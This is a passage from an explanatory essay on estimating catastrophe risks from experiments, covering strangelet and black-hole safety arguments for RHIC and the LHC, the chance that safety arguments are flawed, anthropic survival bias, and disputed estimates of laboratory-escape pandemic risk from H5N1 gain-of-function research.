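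RHIC's results later strengthened the case for safety. It collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and Ellis and colleagues reported that the same simple model of a hot furnace fitted both copper and gold. The particles also came out with a spread of speeds at least as wide as the Moon argument had assumed. LHC collisions would be at least as hot, with protons and neutrons more thinly spread, so strangelets should be even less likely there. CERN's group planned to test the model again with the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions. This is good evidence, but it came from running the machines in dispute, which is the circularity Johnson complained of.

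### Black holes that pass straight through

The difference in speed matters even more for black holes. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be travelling at almost the speed of light. If it had an electric charge, its pull on the surrounding atoms would slow it down. The Earth could stop a charged black hole of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop one well above 100 TeV. A neutral black hole would be affected only by gravity, so it would collide with perhaps one particle on its way through the Earth and carry on into space. The Sun could not stop it either.

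At the LHC, the momentum of the two beams largely cancels, so a few of any black holes produced might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap them. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) estimated this share at between about one in 700 and one in 50,000, using examples with different black hole masses and numbers of dimensions. The survival of the Earth and the Sun therefore cannot rule out danger from neutral black holes, and closing this gap took a much longer argument.

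Giddings and Mangano had to assume that black holes never evaporate but quickly lose their charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles out of empty space. They thought this combination was close to impossible. Hawking radiation, which would make black holes evaporate, depends on very similar quantum principles, and nobody has a consistent theory that allows one effect without the other. But this was the only case left to examine, because a black hole that evaporates is harmless, and the Earth and the Sun already provide a test of charged ones.

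They then asked how fast such a black hole could grow inside the Earth, and chose the fastest rate wherever they were unsure. While it is smaller than the extra dimensions, it pulls in matter much more strongly than ordinary gravity would allow. Once it outgrows them, ordinary gravity takes over and growth slows. In the simplest theories, the more extra dimensions there are, the smaller each one is, so the slow stage begins sooner. With eight or more dimensions in all, counting time as one, a black hole would need about 100 billion years to consume the Earth. With seven it would need at least six billion, which is longer than the Sun has left. With six it might need only tens of thousands of years, and with five the time could also be short.

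For these dangerous cases they turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. A particle crossing a white dwarf meets more than a million times as much matter as it would crossing the Earth, enough to stop even a neutral black hole. This time, wherever they were unsure how fast a black hole would grow, they assumed the slowest rate. Even if all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which make far fewer black holes than protons do, every million years they would produce thousands of the heaviest black holes within the LHC's reach on each white dwarf. A black hole inside the star would grow roughly 19,000 times faster than one inside the Earth. The survival of white dwarfs more than a billion years old therefore rules out such black holes.

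Giddings and Mangano needed heavy white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, because a strong field drains the energy of incoming cosmic rays. They named eight examples, four of them at least about a billion years old, though another measurement suggests a lower mass for one of those four. The sample is small, but in the cases that threaten the Earth, a black hole would destroy a white dwarf within thousands of years, and even the youngest of the eight is about 100 million years old.

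Neutron stars are far denser than white dwarfs, but their magnetic fields are so strong that few of the most energetic cosmic rays reach the surface. Some neutron stars, however, have a companion star, where cosmic rays could make neutral black holes that would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field. Giddings and Mangano used this as extra evidence for cases that white dwarfs do not cover, in which a black hole would grow very slowly inside the Earth anyway. This argument is less secure because it requires a reasonable share of the highest-energy cosmic rays to be protons. Neutrinos could also make such black holes, but as of 2008 no detector had measured neutrinos at the required energies.

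### Plaga's two objections

Rainer Plaga, the former astrophysicist, accepted much of this physics and looked for cases outside it. Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, described a black hole that evaporates very slowly at first and radiates more as it grows. Inside the Earth, it would settle at a steady size and turn everything it absorbed into radiation. He calculated a power of about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, which is 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth, or 12 megatons of TNT every second. White dwarfs are already so hot that astronomers would not notice such a black hole inside one, and the star would survive for longer than its present age, so the age of white dwarfs would not rule out this danger.

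Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that the real power would be about a tenth of a microwatt, lower than Plaga's figure by a factor of 10<sup>23</sup>. Plaga had calculated the radiation from the black hole's mass, using a formula for ordinary gravity that implied a radius of at most 10<sup>-20</sup> centimetres, but the rest of his scenario needed a radius of about 10<sup>-5</sup> centimetres. Smaller black holes radiate more strongly, so his calculation gave far more power to a black hole whose radiation he had assumed to be weak than a normal one of its size would have. In a revised version of his paper, Plaga maintained that the two sides differed only in their starting assumptions. He had borrowed his model from Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms. *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*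 (Casadio, Fabi and Harms, 2009), written after discussions with both Plaga and Giddings, also argued against a danger at the LHC.

Plaga's other objection, still unanswered in late 2009, is simpler and harder to refute. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that every black hole has at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because the usual theory is unreliable below that. But lighter black holes might still form, and they might interact so weakly that they pass through white dwarfs too. Nobody can calculate how they would behave, so the objection identifies a real limit of the proof, though it does not show that any danger is likely. Black holes that interact so weakly would presumably also be slow to start absorbing matter inside the Earth.

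### The LHC's results and larger machines

Years of safe running at the LHC add little to the evidence from natural collisions, which are equivalent to 10<sup>31</sup> LHC programmes, but its searches for new physics tell us more. In 2008, experiments still allowed gravity to become strong at an energy as low as 1 TeV. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) cites later LHC searches that raised that minimum to about 3.5 TeV. If black holes need at least three times that energy, the lightest would have a mass above 10 TeV. Giddings and Mangano estimate that the LHC's planned running would leave fewer than one black hole above 7 TeV trapped in the Earth. The LHC's results have therefore removed much of the reason to worry about it, apart from the lighter black holes in Plaga's second objection.

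The safety argument does not automatically carry over to a larger machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the white-dwarf calculation for a proposed 100 TeV collider. They could still exclude stable charged black holes, but for neutral ones in six dimensions, they could exclude only theories in which gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV. Above that, the black holes are so heavy and interact so weakly that white dwarfs no longer reliably stop them. They also found that Giddings and Mangano's method, which gives every black hole the lowest possible mass, misses about a third to a half of the black holes that the Earth would trap. This gap in the safety argument matters only if Hawking radiation does not exist, and even then a black hole would take at least about 100,000 years to consume the Earth.

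Vacuum decay has become a more specific question since physicists at the LHC discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, because current measurements suggest, though not conclusively, that the Higgs field could drop into a lower-energy state. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) calculated that triggering this would take about 1,000 Higgs bosons packed into the same tiny space. The probability that a collision between two particles would produce such a cluster has hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. On the most generous assumptions, fewer than about 10<sup>70</sup> cosmic-ray collisions have occurred at the relevant energies, so cosmic rays have almost certainly never produced one.

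That makes ordinary colliders safe from this particular danger. But cosmic rays have never brought 1,000 particles together at such energies, so the observational bound does not cover a machine built to do so. Strumia discusses designs for such a machine, which would need energies nearly a million times the LHC's, and calls them unrealistic.

Nature had already produced collisions like those in every collider built so far, many times over, so both sides of the dispute could check their claims against observations. The Earth proved a poor comparison for strangelets, but physicists could use the Moon instead. When they realised that neutral black holes might pass through the Sun, they could look at denser stars. Further measurements could also close the loophole at 100 TeV, starting with the composition of the highest-energy cosmic rays and the number of neutrinos that arrive with them.

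## Allowing for the chance that the assessment is wrong

The case against dangerous black holes at the LHC rests on theories of extra dimensions, estimates of what cosmic rays contain, and the measured masses of eight stars. When an expert derives a tiny probability from an argument like this, the figure holds only if the argument is sound. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* uses the example of a polling model that puts a politician's chance of winning an election at 999,999,999 in a billion. A sensible reader would be much less sure than that, because the model might be wrong.

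In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg expressed the problem as a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

- X is the catastrophe, and P(X) is its overall probability, which is what a decision-maker needs.
- A means that the argument is sound. P(A) is the chance of that, and P(not A) is the chance of a serious flaw. The two add up to 1.
- P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the figure in the expert's report.
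- P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this is usually far below 1.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a million. Then:

P(X) = (10<sup>-9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>-6</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup>

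The true risk is about double the reported one. The first row of the table shows this case, and each other row changes one input.

| P(X\|A) | P(not A) | P(X\|not A) | P(X) | Expected deaths among eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> | 16 |
| 0 | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> | 8 |
| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 10<sup>-2</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 88 |
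| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 8,000 |

Even a proof that disaster is impossible only halves the risk, because the proof might be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* gives the example in the last row, where the calculated risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

Doubt about an argument can also lower the estimated risk, as it would if an expert had calculated that disaster was almost certain. The formula raises the estimate here because almost any other probability is higher than one in a billion. For a risk of, say, 10%, a small chance of error makes hardly any difference.

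### How often arguments fail

Ord and his co-authors looked for error rates in fields where someone had counted mistakes. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about six papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know that a mistake can kill.

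None of these figures comes from risk assessments in physics, and physicists probably do arithmetic more carefully than busy nurses. But small error rates add up over a long argument. The CERN theorists who assessed RHIC reached their limit on the strangelet risk in about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, more than a hundred thousand times their limit of two in a hundred million.

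*Probing the Improbable* divides the possible mistakes into three kinds, so that reviewers can look for each separately:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

A calculation error destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. The wrong assumption about lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin relied on an inadequate theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating it from within.

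In 1999 Wilczek had reasons to think that no existing accelerator could make a black hole. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, later work in string theory undermined his assumptions.

### What Brookhaven's panel called safe

The Brookhaven panel also misinterpreted its own numbers. The first version of its *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, from October 1999, described the CERN theorists' limit as 10<sup>8</sup> times lower than safety required. The panel's benchmark for safety was the rate at which RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime, which implies about a 63% chance of making at least one.

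Kent found the same confusion elsewhere in both assessments. In its first calculations, the panel used the survival of the Moon to derive three limits on the risk: two in ten billion, two in 100,000 and one in 10,000. It said even the two weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN theorists made the same mistake when they promised 500 million safe years. If the yearly risk were as high as their limit allowed, the expected number of disasters over that time would be one.

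In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how the panel had gone wrong. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should already have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. Its survival therefore rules out only a high probability of disaster. If the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving.

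After Kent's criticisms, the panel removed the reassuring phrases and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. It also refined its calculations, which lowered the limits tenfold, but admitted that unlucky properties of strangelets could invalidate all of them. Kent thought this an adequate scientific response. But he understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to have the decision reconsidered. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original text.

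Kent also made an error in his published article, doubling the panel's weakest limit. He corrected it only in 2015, after Johnson asked about the figure.

### How small a risk would be acceptable

Neither group had said in advance what risk it would accept. Kent worked out three possible limits from the expected number of deaths, using the world population at the time, about six billion.

- If a certain loss of one life is not negligible, the total risk from the experiment has to be well below 1 ÷ 6 billion, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>-10</sup>.
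- The British standard for radioactive waste allows an expected loss of 10<sup>-6</sup> × 5 lives a year. Dividing that by 6 billion gives a limit of roughly 10<sup>-15</sup> per year.
- Counting future generations makes the loss about 10<sup>7</sup> times larger, which lowers the limit to 10<sup>-22</sup> per year.

Some policymakers at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent saw no reason why one danger should excuse another that people could easily avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

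He took more seriously the objection that his limits ignore the benefits of research. A large enough benefit might justify a risk above those limits, but the laboratories, which had told the public that the risk was negligible, would then have to argue that it was worth taking.

The two stricter limits are also much smaller than any realistic chance of a mistake. If an argument has a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, showing that a yearly risk is below 10<sup>-15</sup> also requires evidence that the risk would be below one in a billion if the argument were flawed. Kent's limits are useful for showing how much evidence a claim of negligible risk requires, but a regulator who applied them literally could approve almost nothing that could plausibly cause a disaster.

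### The bias in evidence from survival

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a gap in the cosmic-ray argument, which is that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would live in a region that had escaped and would see a long history without disaster. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

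The first solution was to use objects whose destruction would have left observers on Earth unharmed. The other planets from Mercury to Neptune have lasted 4.6 billion years without turning into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. This does not work for vacuum decay, because a bubble of decayed vacuum would expand at the speed of light and reach Earth as soon as it became visible.

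For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age. If catastrophes strike a region at a constant rate, once every τ years on average, its chance of lasting for a time *t* is e<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>. When τ is short, few regions last long, so most observers should live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They combined this with a model of when habitable planets form, and found with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years. Using the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times more likely than accelerators to cause a disaster, they put the yearly accelerator risk below one in a trillion, which they called "reassuringly small".

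In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent found a mistake in this repair. If a catastrophe can only destroy planets that already exist, a planet that formed late is just as likely as an early one to last until observers evolve, so the Earth's age is not evidence about the rate. The argument still works for vacuum decay, which would stop planets from forming at all in the regions it destroyed, and the old planets and stars are still evidence against the other dangers. Kent also showed that the factor of 1,000 shrinks to ten under the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions, and he did not consider a probability of one in a trillion reassuringly small.

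Some philosophers doubt that the bias exists. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the claim that it distorts estimates based on the historical record. One reason for doubt is that humans are more likely to have survived if catastrophes are rare, so our survival is itself some evidence that they are. The dispute does not affect evidence from objects that could have been destroyed without harming the Earth.

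### Arguments that fail together

Additional arguments for safety can reduce the danger from a flaw in the first. Suppose there are three arguments that an experiment is safe, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. But if all three depend on the same assumption, and it has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least one in 10,000.

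Brookhaven's theoretical and observational arguments overlapped. Kent noted that the limits from the Moon and from supernovae also relied on theory to predict how strangelets would form and move, so an error there could weaken both arguments. In Kent (2000), *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he drew the general rule that anyone who claims a risk is below some limit needs at least that much confidence in every assumption behind the limit.

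Kent wrote that paper as a devil's advocate, and it is an example of a deliberate search for errors. The panel had thought that only a "bizarre" distribution of strangelet speeds could invalidate all the limits it had derived from the Moon. Kent pointed out that those limits would also all fail, whatever the strangelets' speeds, if only collisions between two gold nuclei made dangerous strangelets. He also found new gaps in the supernova argument. For example, strangelets in space might react with hydrogen and become harmless, while those on Earth might meet heavier nuclei and grow.

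Kent questioned the panel's view that positively charged strangelets are harmless, because inside the Sun gravity might overcome the electrical repulsion between them and other nuclei. A strangelet could reach the Sun if engineers reused contaminated detector parts in a spacecraft. Kent thought this danger was small, and careful handling of the parts would deal with it.

A shared assumption can also be harmless, as in the black hole argument. If the quantum principles behind evaporation are wrong, black holes will probably not lose their charge either, and the Earth's survival is already evidence against a danger from charged ones. *Probing the Improbable* praised Giddings and Mangano for arranging their arguments so that each covers some of the cases where the previous one fails.

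"Probing the Improbable" recommends having other people repeat the calculations and looking for independent theories that lead to the same answer. It also suggests pairing Calogero's red team with a "blue team" that assesses the risk objectively, with each team revising its work after criticism from the other. Where a model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, assessors can compare those predictions with the record of past accidents. Ord and his co-authors thought these methods could often make errors hundreds or thousands of times rarer, but they had no measurements to support this.

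### The LHC, and the charge that the formula proves anything

CERN's safety group (Ellis and colleagues) gave no probability of disaster but concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns". In the formula, that makes P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the assessment is sound, roughly zero. Almost all the remaining risk then comes from the chance that the assessment is flawed, as Johnson also saw.

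*Probing the Improbable* worked backwards from an acceptable loss. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below 1.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and his co-authors thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted specialists from outside physics to help study the question before CERN relied on the report.

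When Ord presented the argument at Oxford in 2008, Mangano objected that he could apply a one-in-a-thousand chance of error "to everything". Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports the exchange and, in a correction, gives Ord's own estimate of the risk from the LHC as between one in 10,000 and one in a million. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, a risk of one in 10,000 requires a one-in-ten chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed.

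The weakest part of the method is P(X|not A), which nobody can measure. In the table, raising it from one in a million to one in a thousand makes the answer 500 times larger, so a critic can apparently get any answer by choosing the right guess. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* objects more generally that choosing a probability out of ignorance does nothing to constrain the true value, and that the error carries through to the result.

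Leaving out the second half of the formula is still a guess, because it treats the risk from a flawed argument as zero. Price observed that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable in risk management, since doing nothing is also a choice. The guess also has to fit the rest of the evidence, because the other reasons to think the disaster unlikely still count if one argument fails. *Probing the Improbable* answers the objection that its method would forbid dropping a pencil by arguing that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, which is much the answer Hansson would give.

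Critics also have to estimate the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw together, because both depend on what counts as a flaw. Most of the errors behind the 11% figure were slips in rounding or copying, and correcting such slips would rarely change the verdict on an experiment from safe to dangerous. Anyone who counts them as flaws has to accept a very low chance of disaster given a flaw. A high chance is plausible only for rare mistakes that remove the main reasons for thinking the experiment safe. Ord's estimates for the LHC look too high by this standard, because a fatal mistake would have to undermine several arguments that back one another up.

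In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN theorists who assessed RHIC accepted that someone can always invent a hypothesis to defeat a safety argument and, as a further check, asked how contrived it would have to be. Their supernova limit would not hold, for example, if strange matter were stable only in lumps lighter than the Earth. Nothing rules this out, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. Such judgments still involve guesswork, but reviewers can argue more usefully about a particular hypothesis than about the chance of an unspecified mistake.

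The formula can also be applied to its inventors' own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should believe the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that their corrected figure of one in a million is right. The combined risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. This result again depends on their guess of one in a thousand for P(X|not A). If they had used one in a million instead, the combined risk would be barely above one in a billion.

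## Estimating the risk of a laboratory-made pandemic

Physicists could assess the danger from colliders by looking at the Moon and the stars, which have survived similar collisions with cosmic rays. Biologists have no comparable record for an altered virus, because the danger depends on whether someone in a particular laboratory makes a mistake, notices it and stays away from other people. Estimates of that risk have to start from reports of past accidents.

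The dispute began with H5N1, a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people. About 60% of the patients on record had died, but the virus hardly ever passed between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that he had an H5N1 virus that could spread between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. As Doherty and Thomas explained in *Dangerous for ferrets* (2012), virologists generally regard ferrets as the best animal model for human influenza, so the experiments suggested that bird flu might be able to cause a human pandemic.

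Virologists valued this result because some influenza experts had doubted that H5N1 was a serious pandemic threat. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* (2021), both laboratories were also looking for genetic markers that health officials could watch for in wild viruses.

Many epidemiologists thought these benefits were small. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, pointed out that some governments were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations. They also thought the markers were unreliable, because the effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus. One supposed marker of danger appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus but made it neither deadlier nor more contagious.

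Influenza researchers suspended the experiments for about a year in 2012, and in October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work while it sought a proper risk assessment.

### From accidents to expected deaths

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers to give the expected deaths from one laboratory working for one year, or one laboratory-year:

expected deaths = infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection gets out × chance that it then spreads worldwide × deaths in a pandemic

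Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Inglesby, a specialist in health security, took the first number from reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories registered to handle especially dangerous pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. These laboratories operated for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

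Lipsitch and Inglesby combined the second and third numbers into a single chance of 5% to 60% that an infected worker would start a pandemic. Part of the evidence came from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013), which simulated an outbreak among laboratory workers and their contacts. For the last number, Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that past influenza pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and assumed that 1% to 60% of those infected would die.

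Suppose that the chance of spread is 10%, that a quarter of the world's seven billion people catch the virus, and that 1% of them die. Then:

0.002 × 0.1 × (7,000,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.01) = 3,500 expected deaths per laboratory-year

As with the colliders, this figure is an average. It assumes one pandemic that kills 17.5 million people in every 5,000 laboratory-years. Across the full range of assumptions, the expected toll runs from about 2,000 to more than a million deaths per laboratory-year.

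The accident rate is the only part of this calculation that comes from laboratory records, and the evidence for it is weak. With only four infections, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5% by chance alone. The 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at other biosafety levels, because the CDC had not published separate figures, so the real rate at level 3 was probably higher. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from a federal research institute, where workers had caught three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. The CDC reports imply a rate per person more than 160 times lower, largely because they include everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however rarely those people go in.

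Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used the same 0.2% rate to estimate the risk from a whole field of research. If ten laboratories did such work for ten years, the chance of at least one escape would be:

1 − (1 − 0.002)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 18%

They estimated a 1% to 30% chance that an escape would start a pandemic, which makes the risk of a pandemic over the decade between 0.2% and 5%. Their most alarming figure, 27%, relies on an official assessment that estimated about a 70% chance of an escape over 50 years from a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. That assessment covered foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection, so it is a poor guide to how often flu researchers infect themselves. The Department of Homeland Security later cut the 70% estimate to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee rejected the new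 figure too, partly because it was based on too low an estimate of human error.

### Why two estimates differed by a factor of 40 million

In January 2015, Fouchier used the same CDC reports in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* to calculate that an infection would spread beyond his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Rozell complained in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015) that the rival estimates were almost impossible to compare because they used different units. The table gives every estimate per laboratory-year.

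| | Klotz and Sylvester | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection | 0.2% (worst case 2.4%) | 0.2% | Below one in a million |
| Chance that it spreads | 1–30% | 5–60% | Below 0.003% |
| Chance of a pandemic | 0.002–0.06% (worst case 0.7%) | 0.01–0.1% | Below 3 in 100 billion |
| Deaths in a pandemic | Over 100 million | 17 million to 1.6 billion, from their inputs | No figure, but he called the critics' assumptions unrealistic |

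Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the risk is about 40 million times Fouchier's. The gap comes from eight separate reductions that Fouchier multiplied together, rather than from any single assumption.

| Fouchier's assumption | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Only infections with viruses count, and there were none | 4 | No evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
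| Ten people have access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Access is a poor measure of time spent at work |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent infections | 10 | No data behind the number |
| Staff are vaccinated | 3 | Some strains have no vaccine |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Clinical data suggest 5 to 8 |
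| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| The virus is better adapted to ferrets than to people | 2 | The experiments were meant to tell us about people |

Most of the objections come from Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. They also criticized Fouchier for taking the absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years to mean a rate below 1 in 2,044. By the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%. That is only slightly below the 0.2% he was disputing, and the true upper limit is higher still because many of those laboratories did not work on viruses.

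Fouchier's safeguards were real, and his laboratory was probably safer than average. But he multiplied the safeguards' effects as if each would work whether or not the others had failed. Drugs and quarantine together lower his estimate 500-fold, but neither helps if nobody notices the infection. Merler and colleagues' simulations suggested that 5% to 15% of escapes might go undetected. Even at 5%, perfect drugs and quarantine would reduce the risk only 20-fold.

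Several safeguards can also fail at once. In three incidents in 2014, CDC staff moved dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Once a sample has left the building, the laboratory's sealed cabinets and trained staff can no longer protect anyone from it. Fouchier replied that none of these mistakes had infected anyone, so he did not see how they affected his calculations.

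His point about ferrets weakens both the case for the research and the case against it. If viruses that spread between ferrets may not spread between people, the experiments are less dangerous, but they also reveal less about the next human pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby had the reverse problem, since they doubted the predictions but still feared the virus. Their position is easier to defend, because even a modest chance that the virus would spread in people can make an experiment dangerous, whereas a warning system has to be right fairly often to be useful.

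Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted Fouchier's rate of one infection in a million laboratory-years for the sake of argument. If an infection had a 10% chance of starting a pandemic that killed 140 million people, the expected toll would still be 14 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz noted that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers on those terms. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, objected that Klotz had assumed too many laboratories, but the number of laboratories doesn't affect the toll per laboratory-year. His objection to the 10% matters much more. With his own figure of about one in 100,000, the expected toll falls to roughly one death per 700 laboratory-years.

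In the same reply, Fouchier accepted that his factor of ten for better containment needed further analysis, that some bird flu strains had no ready vaccine, and that safety equipment could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He did not publish a new total.

His claim that the next pandemic would more probably come from nature was better supported. Natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, while on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, ten laboratories would cause one every 80 to 1,000 years. But Kent's objection to the asteroid test, that one danger does not justify another, also applies here.

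### The Gryphon study

In March 2015 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the H5N1 experiments, hired Gryphon Scientific, a small consultancy near Washington, to assess the risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reported that the contract was worth $1.1 million and that the study, released that December, ran to 1,001 pages. Gryphon had no virus laboratory of its own to defend, but it had to interview people who worked in such laboratories to learn the details of how they operate.

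Gryphon's study covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, with separate parts on accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a presentation by Gryphon's lead investigator (Casagrande, 2016), described three stages in the analysis of accidents. Gryphon first mapped the combinations of human mistakes and equipment failures that could infect someone. It then simulated whether the infection would escape local control and, finally, how many people would fall ill worldwide.

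Gryphon estimated how much riskier an altered virus was than the natural one, rather than the absolute risk of this research. If workers spill an altered virus as often as a natural one, the unknown rate of spills cancels out of the comparison. In one of Casagrande's examples, a change to a seasonal flu virus makes an outbreak two to three times as likely to escape control and increases deaths tenfold, so the risk is 20 to 30 times as high.

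Most alterations would leave a virus less dangerous than the worst natural strains. The exception was a virus that was as contagious as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected, which would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. Containment also made a large difference to the chance of infection. Gryphon estimated that work on SARS at biosafety level 3 was 3% as likely to infect someone as work on seasonal flu at level 2.

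For seasonal flu, about 2% of laboratory infections would start a local outbreak, and about 20% of those outbreaks would become a pandemic. Each laboratory infection would therefore have about a 0.4% chance of causing a pandemic, less than a tenth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure for the chance of spread.

In a second presentation under the same title, Casagrande explained why the study could not give a rigorous absolute risk. Most dangerous accidents start with human error, but Gryphon found almost no data on human error in biology laboratories, apart from some on animal bites, so it had to borrow error rates from other industries. As a rough illustration in the study, Gryphon supposed that three infections had gone unnoticed in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, though it knew of none. At that rate, laboratories like these might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000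 years.

Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, found it hard to believe that so many laboratories had gone 20 years without an infection. A worker who caught flu would probably blame someone outside the laboratory. Klotz also complained that the chapter on accidents did not give sources for its data and ignored the CDC's accident reports. He then used Gryphon's own numbers to estimate the risk from an altered bird flu virus, assuming that laboratories handled it as carefully as SARS and that a pandemic would kill 90 million people:

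0.0015 × 0.03 × 0.004 × 90,000,000 ≈ 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year

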